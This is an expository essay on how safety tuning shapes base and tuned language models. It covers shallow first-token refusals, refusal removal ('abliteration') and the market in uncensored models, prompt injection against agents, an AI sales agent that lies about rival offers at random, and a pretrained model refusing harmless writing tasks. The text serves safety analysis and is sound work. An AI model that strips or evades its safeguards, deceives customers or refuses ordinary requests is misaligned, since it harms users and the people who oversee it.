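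Most harmful-output rates give every request the same weight, so a model that writes insults but won't help with weapons can score worse than one that helps with weapons but won't write insults. A good average can also hide a weakness on one subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial models would write persuasive messages on subjects such as radicalisation. Among the tuned models tested, recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

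### Why the first few tokens matter

Qi and colleagues also examined how the effect of tuning varies over the course of an answer. They took a harmful answer to each request and, at every token, measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base models' next-token probabilities. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

Safety-tuned models seem to avoid harmful output mainly by starting with a refusal, and base models can already continue a refusal once it has been started. Beginning the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models have learned this pattern from ordinary text, in which people who begin by declining usually go on declining.

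Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why training changes the opening of an answer most. For each token in an example answer, supervised fine-tuning reduces the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The slope of the loss with respect to the token's score is p − 1. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the slope is −0.98, and training raises the score sharply. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.95, the slope is only −0.05, and training raises the score only slightly.

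Their proof assumes that a base model gives the later words a probability close to 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, the average probability rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. The slope would then be about −0.5, so training should also change later words, though less than the first ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data is another cause. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, so the model isn't trained to stop partway.

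Whether a model refuses therefore depends heavily on how its answer begins. This is a particular problem for methods such as BACo, in which the base model contributes most at the start.

Safety tuning doesn't have to be this shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly tuned, but it trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. That training affects the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) orders the safety data in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), even ordinary tuned models have internal activations that still distinguish harmful from harmless text deep into an answer, and a program can use that signal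 to stop the answer.

*SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, has the most relevant result for anyone who wants varied output. After training, the models' probabilities differed from the original model's throughout the answers to harmful requests, but only slightly on general requests. This suggests that safety tuning can leave harmless answers mostly unchanged, although a small change in probabilities is only indirect evidence that those answers stay as varied.

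Standard post-training affects more than harmful output. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a tuned Llama 3 model. Tokens that were more likely under the base model than the tuned one were mostly punctuation and formatting rather than harmful words. The paper attributes this to safety training, but the tuned model had also learned to follow instructions and format answers the way raters like.

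### Models that look safe because they answer badly

A model can have a low harmfulness rate because it is bad at the task. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in Hausa, a West African language. They call it their base model, but it was already tuned before they trained it further. By their count, it refused every harmful prompt in this initial test. However, a Gemini model used as the judge rated 96.2% of those refusals low in quality, and the researchers found that the model often failed to engage with the prompt.

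The refusal count is misleading because the judge had to label each answer safe or unsafe, and the team apparently counted every safe answer as a refusal, including nonsensical ones. The team then trained the model on two sets of Hausa safety data, one with 3,000 examples and one with 10,000. Helpfulness and quality scores range from 0 to 1.

| Version | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality of refusals |
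|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hausa training | 100% | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

All five versions have a perfect refusal rate, although one writes far better refusals than another and one refuses four times as many harmless prompts as another. Because Qwen2.5 already had some safety tuning, part of the 100% in the first row may be genuine refusal, but the study doesn't show how much is genuine and how much is incompetence. A base model that repeats the request or goes off topic can also score well through incompetence. This kind of safety may disappear when a later version gets better at the language.

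Incompetence can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil model that was asked to help disable a work laptop's security logging before taking files. The model agreed, but invented the Windows menu steps it listed. The judge still marked the reply as unusable because the model had complied. An earlier version had answered the same request despite 47 refusals written for it in the training data, so safety examples don't guarantee safe behaviour.

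Testers can catch both errors by also sending harmless requests of similar difficulty. If a model can't explain how to change a tyre, its failure to explain how to steal a car is poor evidence of safety.

### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests coherently. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%. The team counted only answers that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot", so the true rates may be higher.

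*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. The model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts but only 5.5% of the safe ones, so it was clearly responding to the content. It gave harmful answers to 27.3% of the unsafe prompts. The remaining responses to unsafe prompts, roughly 16%, were neither refusals nor harmful, which is another reason not to count every failure to refuse as harm.

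One likely source of these refusals is assistant text in the pretraining data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from Olmo's training sources in which a paragraph begins with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". When they began the model's answers with "I'm sorry", it refused most of the safe prompts as well. This makes Qi and colleagues' result less impressive, since an apology can prevent harmful answers by making a base model refuse useful requests too.

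Assistant transcripts in the pretraining data probably don't fully explain why base models refuse harmful requests. LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, refused about half of the harmful requests in Kissane and colleagues' test. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The team calls these "incompetent refusals" and guesses that the model learned them from people online, who often say they can't help because they don't know how.

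The prompt also strongly affects how often a base model refuses. A commenter on the post tried the test on Pythia 12B, an older base model, and found that it refused 13% of the requests. When the prompt began by introducing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them. Researchers who change the prompt should therefore measure the refusal rate again.

### Competence and the safety gap

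A harmful answer is more dangerous if it is correct. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two in one score:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about subjects related to weapons and cyber attacks that the model answers correctly. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in score between a tuned model and the same model with its refusals removed.

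The team tested tuned Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals barely changed it. Most original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while models without refusals complied with up to 95%. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. Most original models scored below 0.05, so testing only those models would not show that the danger grows with model size. Qwen2.5 models followed the same pattern.

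Those scores understate the effect of size, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, the smallest model scores 0.40 on knowledge and the largest scores 0.80.

The formula may overstate the absolute danger, though, because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the quiz, and writing a workable procedure is harder than choosing one of four answers. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this and call the score a proxy. They also checked whether removing refusals made the models worse at ordinary questions. One method lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in the larger models, while another hardly changed it.

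The toolkit focuses on chat models, so these results include no base models. A base model probably has much of the same knowledge as the tuned model built from it, but it is hard to direct. It may repeat the request, turn it into a list of questions, or drift off the task after a correct first step. Without examples in the prompt, base models did badly even on Sorensen and colleagues' harmless tasks. A model with its refusals removed follows a dangerous instruction as competently as an ordinary one and can answer follow-up questions. A lightly tuned model can do the same when it complies, but how often it complies varies widely.

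A model with its refusals removed is more useful than a base model to someone with harmful aims, though its output is less varied. Base models are not safe either. The ones Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to most requests, and a user who has learned to get good stories from a base model could use the same skill to get harmful output.

Developers can weaken a model's safety by accident too. Li and colleagues found that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were consistently less safe than the models they started from. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that training on harmless maths or coding problems can have a similar effect.

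### Harm that nobody requested

All of these rates measure responses to harmful requests, so they don't count the harmful text a base model can produce from a harmless prompt. For example, if a novelist gives a base model the opening of an angry forum thread about parking, the next posts may well contain slurs the novelist didn't want, because such threads often do.

Bias can arise in the same way. Suppose the news stories in the training data mention a suspect's nationality mainly when the suspect is foreign. A base model that generates fictional crime reports will tend to make the suspects foreign. A tester can detect this only by generating many reports and counting the foreign suspects. Whether the bias matters depends on the purpose. A researcher simulating public opinion may need a model that reproduces people's real prejudices, but a company writing job advertisements needs one that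 does not.

Base models can also reproduce memorised text, including personal details and copyrighted work. The risk depends strongly on the probability the model assigns to each token. If it gives every token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the whole passage in about 37% of attempts (0.99^100). At 0.9 per token, it will do so about once in 38,000 attempts. A song lyric that appears on thousands of web pages is more likely to be reproduced at the higher rate than a letter that appears on one. A lower temperature makes exact copying of a passage like the lyric even more likely.

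Anand and colleagues found that ordinary continuations from base models overlap less with existing text, on average, than human writing does. A few passages could still be copied in full, so anyone who publishes a base model's output should search it for long matches with existing text and for real names, addresses and telephone numbers.

### Safety built in before post-training

Some developers start addressing these problems before they train the base model. Commenters on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* quote the Gemma 2 technical report, which describes filtering the pretraining data to remove unsafe text and some personal information, and to reduce the risk that the model reproduces its training data. They also quote the Qwen2 report, which describes pretraining data that includes instructions with answers and text written by earlier Qwen models. Both developers release the resulting models as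 base models.

A developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). In Dombrowski and colleagues' formula, this lowers accuracy, whereas refusal training lowers compliance. If the filter works, a model that later loses its refusals can provide less dangerous information. This kind of filtering also seems compatible with varied output, because a model can write different poems about coffee without knowing about weapons. However, the model becomes less useful to people who need the missing knowledge for legitimate work, such as vaccine researchers. A broader filter that removed cruelty and deceit could also leave a base model unable to write a convincing villain.

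*Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful material as well as limiting it. It trains the model on safe text first and then introduces harmful subjects in an educational setting. It also turns web texts that a classifier rated as significantly harmful into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. Pretraining on these dialogues deliberately teaches a base model to refuse, whereas Olmo may have learned to refuse from text that happened to be in its pretraining data.

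*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. In a test with adversarial prompts, the ordinary base model produced harmful output 9.89% of the time. Two versions trained with reflections did so 2.92% and 1.01% of the time, before any fine-tuning.

The same paper found that the model from *Safety Pretraining* tended to refuse harmless requests. It refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate", and it declined to design an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children. These are individual examples, not a measured rate, but they show that a writer who switches to a base model to avoid needless refusals may still get them.

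"Base" describes a stage of training, and the developer may already have shaped the model's behaviour by that stage. Two base models of the same size can differ in their knowledge, how often they refuse and how much assistant text was in their training data. Before relying on one, a user should read what the developer has published about filtering and synthetic data, then test the model on harmful and harmless prompts in the format they intend to use.

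## Risks in fiction, games, simulated people and security work

People mostly want less aligned models for fiction, games, simulations of people and security work. These settings differ in who reads the output and what it can lead to. For example, a racist paragraph harms nobody in a draft that a novelist discards, but it might harm a child who reads it in a chatbot's reply.

Missing safety tuning and missing filters can both lead to harm, and the two problems are easy to confuse. A model without safety tuning may write something harmful that nobody wanted, or comply with a request that a tuned model would refuse. A service without a filter passes harmful text on to its readers, whichever model wrote it. Adding a filter doesn't change what the model tends to write. Operators also can't learn what their users are doing from safety tuning alone.

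### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is an online text adventure that the Utah start-up Latitude launched in December 2019. The player types an action, and a language model writes what happens next. In July 2020, Latitude began using OpenAI's GPT-3, which was still a base model. Latitude fine-tuned a version for the game.

According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), players noticed early on that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Others complained that it brought up sex when they had only tried to mount a dragon. Safety tuning is meant to prevent models from producing content like this when nobody has asked for it.

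OpenAI made most of its customers use filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon. OpenAI says that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that Latitude switched on a test filter on 26 April without telling its players. The filter blocked innocent text and missed some stories it should have caught. Players reported that it flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". In VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and that a character who was a mother could no longer hug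 her children goodbye.

Even a much better filter would have wrongly flagged many stories, because most stories broke no rule. Suppose 1% of 100,000 stories contain forbidden material, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. It flags 950 forbidden stories and 1,980 permitted ones, so about two thirds of the flagged stories are permitted. An operator that automatically bans players based on these flags will mostly ban players who broke no rule. Latitude used automatic bans at first and later admitted that some were mistaken.

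Having people check the flagged stories reduces these errors, but players lose privacy. Latitude's staff read flagged private stories, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories. One player told VICE that she used the game to work through her own experience of childhood sexual abuse. A security flaw had also exposed every story in the game. The player who found the flaw analysed 188,000 stories and found sexually explicit words in 31%. In May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the forum 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a company called Taskup, which Latitude says it never used.

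The game's rating on Google Play fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Thousands of players joined the online community of NovelAI, a new competitor that used an open model outside OpenAI's control. A strict filter on one service can therefore send users to another with less oversight, including users who only wanted to write harmless stories.

Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* reports that players found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning. The company removed it and trained a new model, but concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe text. The game therefore kept producing forbidden scenes, and Latitude banned some players for text the model had written. A filter that checks whole stories doesn't show who introduced the forbidden content. Logging the player's words and the model's words separately would have shown whether to correct the player or the model.

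Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's new agreement with OpenAI, under which requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models and the player could continue. This met OpenAI's demands and reduced wrongful blocking, but it left Latitude responsible for what its own models wrote. According to Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon*, the game now has a safety setting for the AI's writing, which defaults to "Safe", and a separate filter for browsing other players' stories, which defaults to "Teen". Players can change both.

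The 2021 reports rely on company statements, players' complaints and one leaked sample, so they don't show how often the filter was wrong. They do suggest that Latitude would have done better to run the filter on stories without blocking anything, count the filter's mistakes and tell players what it was looking for before banning anyone.

### Fiction tools without content filters

Some companies now sell fiction tools without content filters. *Creativity Demands Specialization*, from the newsletter AI Central, describes one, Muse, a model that the company Sudowrite trained on a selection of literary texts. Muse can imitate samples of the writer's own prose and has a creativity dial that runs from 1 to 11.

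Leaving out a content filter is reasonable for a fiction-writing tool. The typical user is an author who reads every draft and decides what to publish, so a murderer's disturbing monologue reaches the person who asked for it. A filter that blocked such scenes would make the tool useless for much crime fiction. An author could still publish copied text without noticing, though a search for long matches with existing text can catch this. Someone could also use the tool to produce illegal material. A narrow filter for sexual content involving minors would prevent much of that and interfere with very few novels.

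A model advertised as having "no content filters" may still have had safety tuning, so it may decline a scene or quietly soften it even if nothing outside the model checks the text. The newsletter AI Central blames safety training for dull fiction and reports that Castalia House, a publisher raising money for its own fiction model, considers mainstream models' fiction unreadable since Claude Opus 4.7. Castalia has a product to promote, and neither it nor AI Central separates the effects of safety training from those of the rest of post-training, which accounts for much of the sameness in models' fiction.

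Role-play services need more protection because no author or editor reviews the model's output before the reader sees it, and the reader may be the person who wants the harmful content. Fortune described Chub, an "uncensored" service where users choose a character from a public catalogue and chat with it. In July 2023 Chub began offering chats through a service built on Meta's Llama 2. The catalogue included sexualised characters presented as minors. The operator can check the public catalogue without reading anyone's private chats, and removing a character stops everyone from using it. The operator still needs an automatic filter for the chats, because a user can describe a forbidden character in a private message.

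### Games and negotiation

West and Potts found that tuned models are poor at using mixed strategies. They suggest that this "may actually be a positive result in terms of model safety", because people and agents use such strategies mainly in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

Random play isn't dishonest in itself. Choosing rock at random in rock-paper-scissors deceives nobody, and poker players accept that their opponents will bluff. Random play becomes a problem when the choice is whether to tell the truth to someone who hasn't agreed to be bluffed.

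Suppose an agent sells used cars, and in 20% of sales a rival buyer has made an offer. The agent can claim to have a rival offer, whether or not one exists, and ask the customer for another $100. The customer would gain $300 from buying at the old price and $200 at the new one. A customer who refuses loses the car if the rival exists and gets it at the old price otherwise. If a share f of the agent's claims are false, refusing gains the customer $300f on average, compared with $200 for agreeing, so the customer does better by agreeing whenever f is below two thirds.

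In 100 sales, the agent can therefore make 20 true claims and nearly 40 false ones before customers should stop believing it. Its most profitable policy is to lie in just under half of the 80 sales without a rival. It also has to choose those sales at random, because customers who shared their experiences could otherwise work out when to refuse. So an agent that randomises well can profit from lies that would fail for a predictable agent.

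But the tuned models' weakness offers little protection against this, since a random-number tool largely removes it, as Foster found. Protection has to come from rules about what the agent may say. A program can let the agent mention a rival offer only if the sales record contains one, cap the price it can agree to and log its promises. The agent can still choose at random when to hold out, which gives the customer no false information.

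Companies should also tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, so that customers can bargain differently if they choose. Many of the players in the games that Shapira and colleagues analysed weren't told, which is acceptable in a supervised experiment with small stakes but not in a company's dealings with its customers.

### Simulated people

A sociologist who uses a model to predict how voters will react to a leaflet about immigration needs it to reproduce the hostile reactions too. If it softens every answer, the forecast will be wrong. Hateful output can be accurate here, and filtering answers one by one can ruin the result. If 20 out of 100 people would give a hostile answer and a filter deletes half of those answers, only 10 of the remaining 90 are hostile, or 11%, which makes the public look much more tolerant than it is.

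Offensive output isn't necessarily accurate. Suppose 30% of one group and 15% of another hold some prejudice. If a model gives that prejudice to every simulated member of the first group, its output reflects a real difference between the groups but is wrong about 70% of the first. Hu and colleagues found that even strong models predicted particular groups worse than whole populations, so researchers need real answers from a group to check whether a simulation describes it accurately or caricatures it.

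The safest arrangement is to keep simulated respondents' individual answers inside the research team and publish only the totals. If the team has to publish examples, it should label them as model output, because a quotation from a simulated Muslim or farmer can easily circulate as a real person's opinion.

GPT-4chan was such a simulation used outside the laboratory. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, took GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He then used the model to run bots that posted on the same board roughly 15,000 times in one day, without telling readers that a program was writing.

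Hugging Face, where Kilcher had shared the model, restricted access to it and then disabled downloads. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning the deployment. Kilcher treated the project as a prank and asked his critics to name a concrete harm. He had a point, because the board was already full of such posts and nobody had measured the effect of adding more. But its readers had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and anyone who downloaded the model could have run it on a forum with younger or more vulnerable users.

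Kilcher deliberately trained GPT-J to write like the board, so the model's lack of safety tuning doesn't explain the outcome. A slur filter would have defeated his purpose. The harm came from showing the posts to readers who thought people had written them. The same model, run on a private computer, could have supplied examples for training a hate-speech detector. Suitable safeguards here are advance review of the experiment, a visible label on the bots and limits on how fast an account can post.

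Base models are especially dangerous here because, as Anand and colleagues found, even the best AI detector misses most of their text. Fake survey respondents are also harder to detect if they run on a base model, since their answers vary more and don't sound like a chat assistant's. A small number of them can distort the results. If 40% of 900 real respondents support a policy and 100 fake ones all support it, the survey will show 46% support. Schaeffer and colleagues already suspected that language models had written most of the answers they tried to collect from people.

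A filter on the model's output can't catch fake survey answers, because a fake answer about bus fares contains nothing harmful. Survey companies have to confirm that each respondent is a real person, for example by recruiting from a list of known addresses.

### Security and red-team work

Security staff often need text that assistants refuse to write, such as a realistic phishing email for a training exercise. Red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, need even more of this kind of text.

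Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is a lightly tuned model for security staff. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) say in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* that strict guardrails often limit the use of commercial models in security work. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B further pretrained on security texts, then trained it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, but did no dedicated safety tuning.

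They then tested it on 400 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. The model refused or answered safely 92% of the time, leaving about 32 unsafe answers. Adding LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks both requests and answers, raised the rate to 99%, leaving about four unsafe answers. The team strongly recommends using such a filter.

Even without the filter, the model did better than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had been through Meta's full post-training. As with the version of Tülu 3 trained without safety data, part of the reason may be that the training data included answers written by models that refuse harmful requests. The instructions the team built into the chat template may also have helped, but a user can change those.

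The result is limited because the 400 prompts were straightforward requests, and the team didn't train the model to resist disguised requests or instructions hidden in text. A score on harmful requests also doesn't measure how often the filter blocks legitimate work. An analyst who pastes in a suspicious program and asks what it does may look a lot like an attacker. Anyone who adds a filter should test it on a few hundred ordinary questions from their own security team and adjust it if it blocks many of them.

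A model with fewer restraints may not know more about security. Weerawardhena and colleagues compared their own model with DeepHat, which its makers left uncensored for offensive security work, and with Qwen2.5, an ordinary tuned model. Each model has 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the scores are the share of answers that were correct.

| Test | Foundation-Sec | DeepHat | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
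| Matching a vulnerability to its type of cause | 0.692 | 0.664 | 0.572 |
| CyberMetric (general security questions) | 0.830 | 0.869 | 0.859 |
| SecEval (general security questions) | 0.833 | 0.880 | 0.870 |

DeepHat scores only 0.01 higher than Qwen2.5 on the two general tests. The tests measure knowledge, not how much time a security team loses to refusals. Still, the scores suggest that a team has little to gain from an uncensored model if an ordinary one already answers its questions.

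In security work, output usually goes to an expert who can judge it and has permission to use it. The main dangers are that someone else gets access and that the expert's tests reach a system outside the agreed exercise. Verifying account holders, running code on an isolated network and logging requests address these dangers without making the model refuse the expert.

### The market in refusal-removed models

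Many people who want fewer refusals download a model with refusals already removed instead of training their own. A common technique for removing them is called abliteration. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) puts downloads in the millions. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells AI security, and download counts don't show how many people use the models or what for. Still, the tenfold rise in listings is significant, and new software lets people without expertise make these models.

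Because these models run on users' own computers, researchers have only anecdotes about their use. NPR reports that people have used them for pornography and that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. It also reports that someone on a crime forum recommended software that removes a model's refusals to a person planning scam calls. Law enforcement may also use such models to simulate attacks, and security staff may use them to catch criminals.

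Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries most about encouragement. Some models with their refusals removed call a plan to build a bomb a great idea, which could push an isolated person further. The removal of refusals probably only partly explains this. The cheerful tone resembles what preference optimisation rewards, and it remains after the refusals are removed. A base model might supply some of the same information, but it has not been trained to encourage its user.

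Tuned models don't always refuse harmful requests. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports a pilot test in which almost a third of models' answers to would-be terrorists gave meaningful help despite the guardrails. The extra risk from removing a model's refusals is therefore the difference between partial and near-total compliance. The article warns that developers can't recall a model once its weights are public. It proposes testing before release how well refusals resist removal, and placing duties on companies that host the models.

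One such company is Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up that sells AI that "doesn't say no", as Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported in September 2026. Its latest model is a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, with refusals removed. The company's page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists red teams, moderation staff, makers of synthetic data, researchers and defence contractors as its customers.

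Abliteration.ai argues that defenders have to reproduce what attackers do, and quickly. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, some security firms find uncensored models valuable for advanced red-team work, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares the models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. In 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the investor Ejaaz Amahadeen fears a grey market in jailbroken models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that an American company is selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

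The underlying model makes these worries more serious. Anthropic claims that GLM-5.3 is close to its own Mythos model in hacking ability, and that it refuses only 6% of harmful requests once modified to remove its refusals (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic sells competing closed models, but it cites a similar claim about hacking ability in a report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

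Abliteration's models still won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, and customers can add a filter with their own rules. The filter works well for a bank that wants its red team to write phishing emails and nothing else, but it doesn't restrain a customer who intends harm, because that customer chooses the rules. Preventing misuse therefore depends on knowing who the customers are, and SC Media reports that the service had no robust identity checks.

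In October 2026, Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI" within days of the disclosure of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*, calls this the worst possible time. But defenders also had an unusually strong need for help, because developers were rushing to repair their sites. A lower price helps both attackers and defenders, while an identity check would slow attackers far more than it would slow a company testing its own website.

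Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, calls AI models tools, and he objects to a very small number of companies deciding what is acceptable. He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. This is a serious argument for giving more people access to unrestricted models. It is weaker against checks by companies that rent them out, since someone who passes a check still gets the model.

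### Private drafts, public chatbots and agents

A model can be safe enough for one deployment and too risky for another. Comparing three uses of a hypothetical model whose outputs are harmful 1% of the time illustrates this.

Suppose a novelist generates 100 passages in a day, sees that one is harmful, and deletes it. A novelist who reads carelessly may miss a libel or a copied paragraph, but has time to look for them before publication.

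A public storytelling game with 20,000 players a day, about the number OpenAI once gave for AI Dungeon, produces a million replies a day if each player gets 50. If 1% of those replies are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones still lets 500 through each day to people who didn't choose the model and may be children. The operator therefore needs both a safety-tuned model and a filter. Safety tuning that reduced the harmful share to 0.1% would bring the 500 down to 50, if the filter still caught the same proportion. The operator also needs age settings and a way for players to report what the filter missed.

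An agent acts through tools, for instance by sending emails, running code or spending money. If a task takes 50 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Nobody may check any of these actions until the task is over. A filter for offensive text is little use, because an instruction like "delete the folder" contains nothing offensive but may destroy a year's work. Harm can also come from the web pages and strangers' emails that an agent has to read. These may contain instructions, and a base model has not been trained to tell them from its operator's instructions.

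For agents, the useful safeguards apply to actions. An operator can give the agent access to only the files it needs, set a spending limit, run its code on an isolated machine and require a person to approve anything that can't be undone. If the task needs variety, a base model can provide it without access to the tools. For example, it can suggest ten subject lines for a newsletter, which a tuned model or an ordinary program checks before a person sends the newsletter.

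## Should every deployed model be safety-tuned?

A novelist's private drafts, a public game and an agent with a bank card need different safeguards. One option is to match the amount of safety tuning to the task. Another is to safety-tune every model a developer releases, since nobody can be sure where it will be used.

### The argument for choosing by task

The argument for using less tuned models runs as follows:

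1. Some valuable tasks need unpredictable output.
2. Standard tuning makes models worse at those tasks.
3. Substitutes, such as better prompts, don't fully restore what tuning takes away.
4. People can contain the harm in those settings by other means.
5. Therefore, a less tuned model is the right choice for those tasks.

A "less tuned" model could be a base model or one that lacks only safety tuning. The conclusion doesn't follow for the latter, because the rest of its post-training has probably already narrowed its output.

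The argument is stronger for base models, but it also needs the premise that base models have drawbacks of their own. A well-prompted tuned model may then be the better choice even if it falls slightly short as a substitute. Suppose a poet finds six good ideas in twenty drafts from the tuned model and seven in twenty from a base model. The extra idea may not be worth reading the base model's failures.

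The premises also have to hold for the same task. When the task is picking random numbers, a random number generator fully makes up for what tuning took away. For bargaining, nobody has shown that base models do better, and an agent may act before anyone can check it. Writing poetry is a more promising use for a base model if the poet reads every draft.

The strongest case for deploying a model without safety tuning is probably predicting a person's next move in a long exchange. Base models did much better than safety-tuned models at this when researchers read the predictions from token probabilities. A program that reads these probabilities produces no text, so there is nothing offensive to filter out. A company could still use the predictions to exploit its customers, but safety tuning wouldn't prevent that.

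Even in these cases, the operator must actually contain the harm, not just be able to. A developer can check this for ten research groups, but not for a million people who download a model.

### The argument for tuning everything

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Developers can't foresee how people will use a model.
2. Models and their output move from one setting to another.
3. External safeguards can fail, and operators can drop them.
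4. What safety tuning takes away is small or recoverable.
5. Therefore, developers should safety-tune every model they deploy.

GPT-4chan illustrates the first two premises, since it began as an open base model and ended up posting on a public forum. The third premise is also sound. If a filter catches 95% of harmful output, as much of it gets through in one day without the filter as in twenty days with it, and safety tuning would limit the damage on that day.

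But safety tuning can also fail or be removed. WXXI News reports that removing the refusals from an open-weight model can take just a few minutes, so for published weights, tuning is weak protection against someone determined to do harm. It better protects people who use the model unmodified, such as a teenager with a storytelling app. The third premise supports having several safeguards, but it doesn't show that tuning must always be one of them.

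How much variety a model loses to safety tuning depends on its earlier training. If a developer has already put a model through instruction training and preference optimisation, most of the variety has probably gone, and adding safety data is unlikely to remove much more. Leaving safety data out of a chat assistant would therefore probably preserve little variety, which strengthens the case for including it. A base model has much more variety to lose. A developer could give it some safety training and little else, but we don't know how much variety would survive.

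The conclusion also depends on what counts as deployment. If a sociologist runs a base model on her own computer and publishes only totals, the public never uses the model. A rule for publicly available models would not apply to her, and neither would the ethics statement by West and Potts, which is about what reaches the general public.

The arguments for tuning every deployed model and for choosing by task conflict less than they seem to, because each is stronger in different settings. The case for tuning is stronger when the public talks to a model directly, since the operator can't rely on users to catch mistakes, and weaker when a known group privately uses a base model for a task that needs one. Publishing base weights is harder to judge, because a sociologist who needs a base model and everyone else can download the same weights.

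### Whether safety must cost creativity

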